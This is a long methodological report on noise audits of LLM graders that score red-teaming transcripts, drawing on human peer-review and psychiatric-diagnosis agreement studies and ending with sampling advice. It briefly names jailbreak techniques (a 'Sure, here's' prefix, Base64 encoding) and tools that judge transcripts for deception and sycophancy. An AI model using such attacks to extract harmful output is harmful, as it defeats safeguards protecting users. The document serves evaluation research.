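# Noise audits of LLM graders in red-teaming

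## What a noise audit is and what LLM graders do

In a noise audit, several raters separately judge the same cases so that researchers can measure how much the raters disagree. The term comes from research on human judgement, and *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) made it widely known with examples of doctors, judges and food inspectors who reach different decisions on identical cases. The same design also suits language models that grade the results of red-teaming. In red-teaming, people or programs attack a language model to see whether they can get harmful output from it, and each exchange is recorded as a transcript. Paying people to read thousands of transcripts is expensive, so a second language model, the grader, usually reads each one and gives a verdict, either a label such as "harmful" or a severity score.

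Some researchers count agreement among graders as evidence that their verdict deserves trust. *ASPI* (2026), a study of attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads, gave 200 examples to two LLM graders, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4. Their chance-corrected agreement on attack success was 0.942, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what the graders' label frequencies alone would produce. Three human raters agreed less, at 0.775 on a related coefficient. The paper supports its evaluation with the agreement between the two models and a check of the models against the humans (0.905). The human check is stronger evidence, because two models can agree closely and still be wrong about the same transcripts.

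### Bias and noise

Bias is the average error of a set of judgements. Noise is unwanted variation among judgements of the same case. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the difference with four teams at a shooting arcade. The biased team's shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the rifle has a bent gunsight. The noisy team's shots scatter all around the bull's-eye. A third team is both biased and noisy, and the fourth shoots accurately.

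The two faults add up in a simple way. As Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the equation is trivial but important:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose a transcript's true severity is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and four graders score it 3, 5, 7 and 9. Their errors are −1, 1, 3 and 5. Bias is the average error, which is 2, so bias² is 4. The errors lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from that average, so noise² is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. The mean squared error is (1 + 1 + 9 + 25) / 4 = 9, which is the sum of bias² and noise².

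Averaging the four scores gives 6, which removes the scatter but leaves the error of 2. If all four graders instead answered 9, noise would fall to zero, but the mean squared error would rise from 9 to 25.

The equation also works for yes-or-no labels. If "harmful" counts as 1 and "harmless" as 0, and three out of four graders call a harmless transcript harmful, the mean squared error is 0.75. This is the sum of bias² (0.5625) and noise² (0.1875).

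Measuring the bias in these examples requires knowing the true severity, but measuring the noise requires only the scores, because 3, 5, 7 and 9 have the same spread whether the right answer is 4 or 8. Kahneman and his co-authors compare this to looking at the back of a target, where you can see the scatter of the holes but not the bull's-eye. A noise audit therefore needs no correct answers, which is useful in red-teaming, where correct answers are difficult and sometimes impossible to establish. When Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) labelled model outputs by hand in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, they found that an annotator who can program can judge whether a piece of code would work, but may have no way to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country's history is false.

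A noise audit measures how much grades vary without comparing them to the correct answers, so it can't detect bias. Grades with little noise can still all be too harsh or too lenient.

### The insurance study

The best-known noise audit, which Kahneman described to the economist and podcast host Levitt, took place in an insurance company. The company wrote realistic cases and gave them to several dozen underwriters, who each set a premium for every case. To measure disagreement in a way that was easy to explain to executives, the audit used the difference between the premiums of two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by the average of the two premiums.

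Before they saw the results, most of the executives expected that figure to be about 10 percent. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports a median difference of 55 percent for underwriters and 43 percent for the claims adjusters who decided payouts. Kahneman, talking to Levitt, rounded the first figure to 50. Insurance Thought Leadership cites one pair of quotes, $9,500 and $16,700, whose difference of $7,200 is 55 percent of their $13,100 average.

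Such errors do not cancel out over many policies, because a quote that is too low wins business that loses money, and one that is too high drives the customer to a competitor. Kahneman recalled that the company put the cost at probably more than a billion dollars a year. When Kahneman and his coauthors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected among experts, the median answer was also 10 percent.

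The underwriters in the study held the same job at the same firm and answered the same question. They were interchangeable, so the firm had no use for their differences. Variation among raters who have different jobs may be wanted, in which case it is not noise.

### Level, pattern and occasion

Noise has three components, and Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, explains them with judges who decide on disability benefits or asylum.

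Level noise is variation that arises because some raters are more severe on average than others. Kahneman and his co-authors cite a study of randomly assigned asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. Graders show level noise when one labels 30% of a set of transcripts harmful and another labels 50% of the same set harmful.

Pattern noise is the disagreement between raters over particular cases that remains after differences in their average severity are removed. Judge Williams is reluctant to grant benefits for depression but generous with chronic pain, and Judge Johnson is the opposite, though their overall approval rates may be identical. Two graders would show pattern noise if one excused harmful content inside a short story and was strict about chemistry, while the other did the reverse.

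Occasion noise is variation in one rater's judgments of the same case at different times. In Sunstein's example, a judge may be harsh when tired and lenient when cheerful. An LLM grader can label the same transcript "harmful" on one run and "harmless" on the next because a language model usually picks each word at random, according to probabilities it computes.

*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, explains that the book divides noise into level noise and pattern noise, and divides pattern noise into a stable part and occasion noise. From here on, this report uses "pattern noise" to mean only the stable part.

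LLM graders can be noisy for two reasons, despite claims that algorithms are free of noise. Random sampling can produce occasion noise within a single grader. Teams also choose different models and prompts, so a transcript's verdict depends on whose grader is used. Even if every grader repeated itself perfectly, level noise and pattern noise between graders would remain. Sunstein says that algorithms give the same answer every time, "so they cannot be noisy", and Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that they eliminate noise so long as the algorithm does not change. The law review objects that this is true of rules a programmer writes down but much less obviously true of machine learning.

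### From attack to attack success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formal account of the red-teaming pipeline. It begins with a base prompt, a plain harmful request. An attack transforms this prompt, for instance by adding "Begin your answer with 'Sure, here's'" or by encoding the request in Base64, which represents data as ordinary characters. The target model, running with a particular system prompt and sampling settings, responds to the transformed prompt. The grader reads the request and the response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that received a 1.

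Their account also includes an imaginary second grader, an "oracle" that applies the intended definition of harm without mistakes, as an expert adjudicator of a company's policy might. Red-teamers want to draw conclusions about the oracle's verdicts but have only the actual grader's. A noise audit examines grading, the last step of the pipeline. It holds the transcripts fixed and changes only the grader, which isolates the variation that grading adds.

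Transcripts may be much longer than one request and one reply. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an "auditor" model holds a conversation with the target model, simulates the results of its tool calls and can roll the conversation back to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript from 0.0 to 1.0 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these scores inform decisions of some importance. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, developed with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute, also has a judge model apply a consistent rubric. A consistent rubric should help, but if one grader scores each transcript only once, there is no second score to compare with the first, however noisy the grader is.

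Graders come in two main types. Some, such as Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier, are fine-tuned safety classifiers, which are language models trained further on labelled examples until they do little except sort text into safe and unsafe. Others are general chat models, such as GPT-4o, that receive a rubric in their prompt along with the transcript. A chat model takes much of its definition of harm from the prompt, so users can change that definition by rewriting the prompt. They can change a classifier's definition only within limits, because the classifier learned it in training. Prompts in the literature range from a single line asking for a harm rating between 1 and 5 to rubrics with many rules.

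Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 51.3% used classifiers and 46.1% used LLM judges, often combined with each other or with cruder methods such as searching for refusal phrases. Graders of the same type can disagree, just as graders of different types can. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran two fine-tuned graders over 5,269,564 model outputs and found gaps between them of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across target models.

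The experiment by Wan and colleagues comes close to a noise audit of the field's evaluation practices. They applied eight evaluators (one search for refusal phrases, three classifiers and four GPT-4o prompts) to identical outputs. On 520 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 1.9% according to the HarmBench classifier and 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation model. The two evaluators also disagreed about which target model was more vulnerable. Llama-2 was more vulnerable than Llama-3 according to the HarmBench classifier, though not significantly so after correction for multiple tests, and less vulnerable according to the moderation model.

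Their counts also show that raters can have similar averages despite pattern differences. Across 1,040 responses, the moderation model flagged 58 and the human annotator flagged 48, which gives success rates of 5.6% and 4.6%, but both flagged only 13 of the same responses. The moderation model has no category for misinformation, so it did not flag fake news. It also classifies the response without the request, so it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

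Some of this disagreement is plain error, like the flagged refusals, and some arises because the evaluators apply different criteria. The HarmBench classifier checks for an unambiguous instance of the behaviour that the attacker requested, whereas Llama Guard 3 checks for text that is unsafe in itself. Evaluators with different criteria are not interchangeable in the way the underwriters were, so an audit that mixes them measures differences of definition together with noise.

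Overall agreement was high, but it came mostly from easy cases. All eight evaluators gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 responses (89%), and that verdict was nearly always "no". They split on the other 112, including 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator considered successful attacks.

### Two senses of independence

A noise audit works only if the raters judge separately. Kahneman told Levitt about a university where two people graded each applicant's essay, and the first wrote the grade on the front page. A psychologist advising the university suggested writing it on the back, so that the second reader would not see it. The staff replied that they used to do it that way, but there had been too much disagreement. Showing the second reader the first grade hid the noise and made the second grade less useful as a check. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that the same thing happens in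 meetings when the boss is the first to estimate next year's inflation, because the other estimates then drift towards the boss's.

The equivalent precaution is easy to take with LLM graders. Each one reads the transcript in a fresh session, with no other grader's verdict or reasoning in its prompt. The graders are then independent in the sense that none has seen another's answer.

"Independent" also has a second sense, which running graders in separate sessions does nothing to ensure. Graders are conditionally independent if, once the true label and difficulty of a case are known, knowing one grader's error doesn't help predict another's. Two models trained on similar data may well fail this condition even if they never communicate. *ASPI* calls its two graders "independent judge models", which is a fair description in the first sense. A coefficient of agreement between them cannot show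 whether their errors are conditionally independent.

An example shows the gap between the two senses. Suppose two graders each judge 100 equally difficult transcripts and get about 10 wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right on about 81 transcripts and both are wrong on about 1, so they agree on about 82, and about 1.2% of their agreed verdicts are wrong. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on all 100, but 10% of their agreed verdicts are wrong, about eight times the rate for independent errors.

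## What agreement studies found in peer review and clinical diagnosis

Researchers studied whether experts agree long before anyone used language models as graders. They had several reviewers judge the same manuscript or grant application, and pairs of clinicians diagnose the same patient. Noise audits of LLM graders use the designs and agreement coefficients from these studies, along with some assumptions that fit people better than they fit models.

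### Journals and conferences

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Many reported an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between manuscripts. The ICC would be 1 if reviewers always gave a manuscript the same score. The mean was 0.34, or 0.23 with larger studies weighted more heavily. Other studies reported Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement on labels such as "accept" and "reject", and its mean was only 0.17.

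Large studies found less agreement than small ones. Bornmann and colleagues conclude that reports of high agreement deserve less trust, since small studies that find low agreement may never be published. A team that checks its own LLM graders has a similar incentive to publish the agreement coefficient only when it is high.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice compared two committees' decisions on the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They split the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about 10% of the 1,678 submissions, also chosen at random, to both. Each paper normally had at least three reviewers. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43 (26%). Each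 committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23%), compared with the 35% expected if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Again, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

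The two committees agreed on 77% of papers, but most of these were papers that neither accepted. The 77% also includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers. They agreed least about which papers were best. One committee chose 29 papers for talks and "spotlights" and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were chosen by both.

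The 2021 reviewers could also flag papers for an ethics review. This part of the experiment most resembles red-team grading, because the reviewers were looking for a few worrying items among many harmless ones. One set of reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only 3. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the flags carried some information, but whether a paper went to an ethics review still depended mostly on who read it.

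Cortes and Lawrence also fitted a model to about 6,000 scores from individual reviewers:

score = quality of the paper + severity of the reviewer + remainder

The variances of the three terms were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Differences in severity, which are level noise, made up only 9% of the total. The residual term made up 46%. It combines pattern noise and occasion noise, which can't be separated because no reviewer scored the same paper twice. NeurIPS chairs had been correcting scores for severity since at least 2005, but the correction probably removes only a small part of the noise.

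### Grant applications and the choice of cases

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. Their result is the most pessimistic: the reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, a news report from the researchers' university, writes that each reviewer was consistent in converting the number of weaknesses into a score, but that the conversion differed between reviewers. Hamilton adds that the NIH had funded all 25 applications, either immediately or after revision.

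Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, replied that this choice of applications could explain the result. The ICC is a ratio:

ICC = variance between applications / (variance between applications + variance among scores for the same application)

Suppose the variance between applications is 1 and the variance between reviewers of the same application is 2, so the ICC is 1/3, or 0.33. If researchers keep only the strong applications, the variance between applications might fall to 0.1. The ICC then drops to 0.1/2.1, or 0.05, even though reviewers disagree as much as before.

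Erosheva and colleagues demonstrated the effect with scores for 2,076 NIH applications of all quality levels. The ICC for a single reviewer was 0.34, but it fell to exactly zero when they kept only the best applications and these made up less than about 69% of the total. They also note that Pier and colleagues had only 83 ratings, about three per application. With so few ratings per application, the usual estimation method can return zero when the true value is higher.

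The finding of zero agreement therefore does not show that NIH review as a whole is arbitrary, though it does suggest that reviewers' scores are a poor guide to ranking strong applications. Erosheva and colleagues object that the NIH asks reviewers to score against the full range of submissions, not to make such fine distinctions. Similarly, an audit of LLM graders will produce a lower agreement coefficient if every transcript is borderline than if the same graders judge a mix of obvious refusals and obvious successes.

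Some studies have found more agreement. In the European Union's Marie Curie programme, three raters separately scored each of 24,897 proposals. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, report that the raters' median average deviation was 5.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which they consider good. Unlike the ICC, this measure does not account for how much the proposals differ. A deviation of 5 points is small if proposals score anywhere from 20 to 90, but large if nearly all score between 80 and 95.

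*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* attributes part of peer review's bad reputation to Cohen's kappa. Using an alternative kappa, it found that referees at a German medical journal agreed substantially about acceptance, but not about rejection.

### Noise audits of research, and the limit on citation metrics

Few studies of peer review are presented as noise audits. One exception, *A noise audit of the peer review of a scientific article* (Bonavia and Marin-Garcia, 2023), sent a single manuscript to 18 reviewers of an operations management journal, who did not know that the journal had already accepted it. Thirteen recommended acceptance or minor changes, three wanted major changes and two wanted to reject it. Of the 153 possible pairs of reviewers, 78 would have both been favourable, 65 would have split and 10 would have both been unfavourable.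 Because there was only one manuscript, the audit can't show whether the five unfavourable reviewers are severe in general or just disliked this paper.

In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analysed 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts gave to 193,128 papers on H1 Connect, a platform where experts recommend published biomedical research. Papers had only about 1.2 ratings each on average. In a simple model, differences in the experts' severity explained 26% of the variance and differences between papers explained 18%. In a second model, which also let each expert give different weight to features such as novelty, the experts accounted for 61% of the variance, and papers and journals together for 7%.

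The 61% figure warrants some caution. The data contain only about 1.2 ratings per paper, so most papers have no second rating to compare with the first. Ward and colleagues got similar results when they kept only papers with at least two ratings. But the "features" come from tags that each expert chose for the paper, so experts who use the tags differently may look as if they value research differently. A crossed design, in which every rater judges every case, avoids both problems. It would take an enormous amount of experts' time on this scale, but it is often practical with LLM graders.

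Ward and colleagues also looked for bias linked to gender and to where authors and experts work, and found that it explained less than 1% of the variance. They conclude that "the problem is noise, not bias". Their conclusion holds only for the biases they measured, since a noise audit can't detect an error that all the experts share.

Noise can create bias when a scale has a top mark. Reviewers cannot overrate a paper that deserves the top mark, so any error lowers its score. *Distortions from Unbiased Noise in Sequential Review* simulates the UK's Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of university research, and finds that noise makes the best departments look worse than they are. Severity scores for transcripts usually have a maximum too, so noisy graders will tend to underrate the most harmful ones.

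Noise in reviewers' scores also limits how strongly any other measure can correlate with them. A citation metric that measured research quality perfectly would have a correlation with one reviewer's scores equal to the square root of the ICC, as long as the reviewer's errors were unrelated to the metric. With an ICC of 0.34, that is about 0.58. Averaging three reviewers raised the ICC in the NIH data to 0.61, which raises the limit to 0.78. A correlation of 0.5 between citations and a single reviewer's scores would therefore be close to the maximum and would not prove that the metric is poor.

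This limit of 0.58 is higher than the 0.34 correlation between two reviewers because the perfect metric adds no noise of its own. For the same reason, an LLM grader can match human labels better than one human matches another.

The correlation between review scores and actual citation counts may be much lower than the limit. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation (0.05) between the two among 414 accepted papers. Accepted papers have all passed the same selection, so they differ less from one another, which tends to lower the correlation. The scores were also never meant to predict citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, scores and citations did correlate. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but bad at picking out the best.

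### Psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatrists tested agreement on diagnoses for the fifth edition of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes trials at eleven academic centres, where two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions and independently decided whether particular diagnoses applied. The clinicians had training in the diagnoses and used a computerised checklist, according to the editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*. To make the estimates of agreement more precise, the researchers grouped patients by their existing diagnoses before sampling them, as *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) explains.

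Agreement varied widely between diagnoses. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* gives a kappa of 0.28 for major depressive disorder. The other values come from Seemüller, in *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the manual of the same name.

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
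| Binge eating disorder | 0.56 |
| Schizoaffective disorder | 0.50 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |

A single average would have hidden the low agreement on depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry. Graders of red-team transcripts may likewise agree about bomb-making instructions but disagree about harassment, so it makes sense to report agreement separately for each category of harm.

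Some of the disagreement in the trials may have come from the patients, who could feel different on another day or tell the second clinician something they had not told the first. A transcript stays the same, so any difference between two verdicts comes from the grading. The trials also could not isolate occasion noise, because a different clinician did the second interview. To measure it in a radiologist, for example, researchers have to show the same scan twice and wait long enough between readings for the radiologist to forget the first. With an LLM grader, they only have to submit the same transcript again in a new session.

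### What the human studies take for granted

All of these designs treat raters as interchangeable members of a profession, like the underwriters in the insurance study. The NeurIPS chairs split their reviewers at random, so there was no reason to expect either committee to be better.

The studies also depend on raters working separately. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) presents figures from an earlier experiment in which reviewers scored applications alone and then discussed them in panels. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient, was 0.08 before the discussion. Afterwards it was 0.67 among members of the same panel, but −0.05 between panels. Discussion had increased agreement within panels but not between panels that discussed the same applications. The final scores from a single panel would therefore have made the process look fairly reliable.

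Another assumption is that raters' mistakes are at least partly independent, so that a second opinion adds information. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees disagreed on some papers because one noticed an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. If both had missed the problem, the second review would not have helped.

The benefit of averaging rests on the same assumption. In the earlier example, with variances of 1 and 2, averaging three reviewers' scores divides the second variance by three, and the ICC rises from 0.33 to 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. The improvement in the NIH data is nearly the same, from 0.34 to 0.61, because Erosheva and colleagues calculated the 0.61 with the same formula. The formula treats whatever reviewers share as a property of the application and the rest as independent error.

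Shared mistakes therefore count as quality. Cortes and Lawrence call the first term of their model "objective quality", but they define it as the part of the score common to all reviewers. As they point out, two committees that chose papers by the number of references would be consistent but not correct. If the variance between applications were 1 and a shared mistake like this contributed 0.4 of it, averaging a thousand reviewers would bring the ICC close to 1, but 40% of the variation in the averages would still be error.

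Human raters who trained in the same field share some mistakes, so they don't fully meet the assumption that raters' errors are independent. But they have different teachers and careers, and they get tired on different days. Two LLM graders may have learned from much of the same text, and two prompts for the same model share all of its training.

### Error or legitimate disagreement

The philosopher Lee argues in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* that low agreement between reviewers counts against peer review only if each submission has a single true quality that every reviewer is trying to measure. Editors may deliberately choose one reviewer for statistics and another for theory, and a paper can be strong in one and weak in the other.

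Lee adds that reviewers with the same expertise can reasonably disagree. Following Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher of science, she observes that defining a criterion does not settle how to apply it, so two experts may both value novelty and still disagree about whether a paper is novel. She cites an analysis of more than 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts, in which pairs of reviewers rarely commented on the same points. The analysis doesn't show whether the reviewers noticed different real features of the papers or missed valid objections that the other raised. Lee leaves open how much disagreement is reasonable, but concedes that low agreement is still a problem when a paper's fate depends on which reviewers it happens to get.

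Bonavia and Marin-Garcia's case centres on that luck. They argue that reviewing is a matter of judgement, not taste. Two specialists may like different paintings, but they should not put very different prices on the same one. If a journal picks reviewers more or less at random from a pool of equally qualified people, publication becomes partly a lottery, even if each reviewer could defend their opinion.

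Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs who had handled the split papers why the committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, chairs said that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they said that the other committee was right. The survey covered fewer than half of the split papers, and people are slow to admit mistakes, so 7% probably understates the errors. An overlooked flaw in a proof, for example, is an error rather than a difference of view.

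In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested whether factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another predicted disagreement, and most of the effects were small. This counts somewhat against the view that most disagreement comes from reviewers' different backgrounds, although these records may describe expertise too crudely to settle the matter. The study's *Registered report protocol* accepts that some disagreement between people with different expertise is desirable.

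How much disagreement matters depends on how the judgements are used. An editor who reads two conflicting reviews can learn from both. An attack success rate normally rests on one verdict per transcript, and nobody weighs the reasons behind it, so the result depends partly on the luck of which grader was used, just as a paper's rejection can depend on which reviewers it gets. But if graders split because the rubric doesn't say whether a dangerous recipe inside a short story counts as harmful, the red team has to decide what it means by harm. Rewording the prompt until the graders agree could settle that question without anyone noticing. Cortes and Lawrence warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. Committees will inevitably make some mistakes, and a little variation may keep them from rejecting the same kind of good paper every year.

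## Choosing the transcripts, the graders and the repeat runs

An appendix to *Noise* describes how to audit people's judgements. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarises the procedure in seven steps, and EWOR, a programme for start-up founders, summarises it in ten. Each step has an equivalent for LLM graders.

1. Assemble a team. A human audit needs a project manager, experts on the judgement, a sponsor who answers for its quality, and the people who will act as judges. With LLMs, the graders take the last role. The sponsor is whoever relies on the attack success rate, such as the person who approves a model's release.
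2. Choose a judgement that participants can make from written material and express as a number. Grading a transcript meets both conditions, with labels coded as 1 or 0.
3. Prepare the cases. Experts have to invent realistic ones for people, but a red team can choose from its real transcripts.
4. Prepare a questionnaire about the reasons for each judgement. People fill it in after the last case. A grader that starts afresh with every transcript must give its reasons in the same reply as the verdict. If its usual prompt asks only for a label, the reasons should follow the label, where they can't affect it.
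5. Meet the sponsors and ask how much disagreement they expect.
6. Run the study. Organisers call it a "decision-making study", promise anonymity, and have everyone work at the same time but apart. Graders should likewise get their ordinary prompt, with no mention of an audit. A short study period still makes sense, because a provider may update a model halfway through. Graders don't need anonymity, and Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, recommend reporting each judge's results separately.
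7. Analyse the results and suggest improvements, such as better training for people or a clearer rubric for graders.

The fifth step prepares the people who will receive the results, and it is easy to skip when the raters are software. Process Street's *noise audit workflow template* repeats a question from the book: if the audit finds a lot of noise, will people accept that the real judgements are noisy too? If they won't, the audit is a waste of time. Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise* describes two financial firms whose executives, like the insurer's, guessed far too low. They estimated the noise at 5–10%, when the actual figures were 48% and 60%.

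A red team could ask its sponsors to predict how many of 100 transcripts two graders will disagree on, and to say how large a change in the attack success rate would alter a release decision. Writing the answers down prevents bargaining later. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested whether judge models picked the better of two answers. They decided beforehand that the lower confidence limit on a judge's success rate had to reach 0.75, and they recorded a miss when one judge's limit was 0.745.

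### Sampling the transcripts

Graders may disagree more about some attack types, target models or harm categories than others, so the sample should cover all of them. For example, five attack types, four target models and five harm categories make 100 combinations. Drawing two transcripts at random from each gives a sample of 200, with 40 per attack type, 50 per target model and 40 per harm category. That is enough for a rough comparison of harm categories, but two transcripts are too few to assess any single combination.

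Usami and colleagues sampled in this way, taking 17 questions from each of six categories without looking at any judge's verdicts. A larger follow-up showed that a judge can pass overall and still do badly in one category. One judge passed their test over all 485 questions, but under the stricter of two prompts it chose the right answer on only 58 of the 154 questions about following precise instructions.

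The analysis also needs to treat target models separately. *The Stability Trap* (2026), a study of graders that check whether models followed instructions, measured stability separately for each of 16 pairings of grader and generating model. Pooling the verdicts would have mixed differences between the generating models with instability in the graders.

A representative sample contains few transcripts that graders disagree on. The evaluators that Wan and colleagues compared disagreed on about 11% of responses, so a random sample of 200 would include about 22 of them. The alternative is to oversample borderline transcripts and weight the results to correct for it.

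Suppose a red team has 10,000 transcripts, of which 9,000 look clear and 1,000 look borderline, and it draws 100 of each. Two graders disagree on 4 of the clear ones and 30 of the borderline ones. The raw disagreement rate is 34/200, or 17%, which is much too high for the whole collection. Each clear transcript in the sample represents 90 in the collection, and each borderline one represents 10, so the weighted rate is:

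(4 × 90 + 30 × 10) / 10,000 = 6.6%

With oversampling, the standard error of the overall rate is about 1.8 percentage points, the same as for a representative sample of 200. Oversampling also reduces the standard error of the disagreement rate among borderline transcripts from about 10 points to 5, because a representative sample would contain only about 20 of them.

The same weights work for attack success rates and other averages. For a chance-corrected coefficient, the team has to weight the counts of agreements and disagreements before calculating the coefficient from them. The weights also depend on which population the team wants to describe. Usami and colleagues point out that a pooled figure is meaningful only once the evaluators have declared the mix of cases they expect in use.

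A team should not use the graders it is auditing to pick borderline transcripts. If it picks transcripts on which two of these graders disagreed once, some of those disagreements will be due to chance, and the graders will seem to agree more on the next run. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) used a held-out judge to screen benchmark questions for how well they separated AI systems.

Some measures of noise change with the mix of cases even when nobody disagrees. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, examined a version of pattern noise calculated as the standard deviation of the cases' average labels. If all annotators agree that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and the other 40 are not, it equals 0.49. If they all agree that 90 are plausible and 10 are not, it equals 0.30. It should be zero both times,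 because differences between cases are not noise. An audit therefore needs a measure that leaves those differences out.

### Why flagged transcripts are not enough

Auditing only the transcripts that one grader flagged as harmful can inflate the disagreement rate and make the other grader look too lenient. Suppose graders A and B each flag 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and 60 of these are the same. Over the full set, the two graders are equally severe and disagree on 80 transcripts, or 8%. Among the 100 that A flagged, they disagree on 40%, and B looks much more lenient because the audit leaves out the 40 transcripts that B flagged and A passed. Auditing only B's flags would make A look more lenient instead.

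Cohen's kappa falls from 0.56 on the full set to 0 on the transcripts grader A flagged, because A's labels don't vary there. Repeat runs on these transcripts are also misleading, because A can only remove flags, which makes it seem to have become more lenient.

Weighting cannot fix this sample, because it contains no transcripts that A passed. The team could instead audit all 100 transcripts that A flagged and a random 100 of the 900 that A passed, giving each of those 100 passed transcripts a weight of 9. It would probably find only four or five that B alone flagged, so its estimate of their total number would be rough.

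### Which graders, and what makes a grader new

An insurer can list its underwriters and audit a random sample of them, but nobody has drawn up a comparable list of acceptable LLM graders. Anand says that no published work on judged benchmarks defines the pool of judges to which its results apply, and he shows that the choice of pool matters. For MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, he estimated the highest reliability that a single judge could reach with unlimited questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.600 for a pool of nine judges and rose to 0.798 when he left out a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a copy of another judge reached through a different provider.

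A team therefore has to write its own list of graders, and a rule for which ones to include, before it sees the results. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) offer one possible rule in *When No Benchmark Exists*. Their open-source tool, SimpleAudit, uses one model to question the target model and another to judge the conversation. They compared four judges with GPT-5 and rejected the two smallest for missing severe failures. The smallest gave a mild rating or a pass to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 rated as severe. The two larger judges did so about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 4% of the time on a second run.

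Even with a good rule, if a team chooses four graders from the list for convenience, the results describe only those four, because they are not a random sample of the list.

Usami and colleagues define a judge as a combination of model version, chat template, rubric, sampling settings, the software that extracts the verdict, and the system that runs the model. If any of these changes, they count it as a new judge. The distinctions for a noise audit are as follows:

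| What changes | What it counts as |
|---|---|
| Model, or version of the same model | New rater |
| Wording of the prompt or rubric, with the same definition of harm | New rater |
| Sampling settings or verdict-extracting software | New rater |
| Definition of harm | New question, so the variation is not noise |
| Nothing except that the grader is called again | New occasion |

Results are hard to interpret when the rater and the occasion change together. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) had a judge assess each response three times, using a differently worded but equivalent prompt each time. This helps average out the effect of wording, but a split verdict could come from either the wording or chance. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) separates the two by also rerunning the original judge. If a rerun changes 6% of verdicts and a new prompt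 changes 10%, the prompt accounts for the additional 4 percentage points.

Every grader needs its own repeat runs. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) ran three small judges repeatedly on the same translations and found that random variation in scores was nearly five times as large for Llama-3.1-8B as for Qwen2.5-7B.

### The SimpleAudit rule

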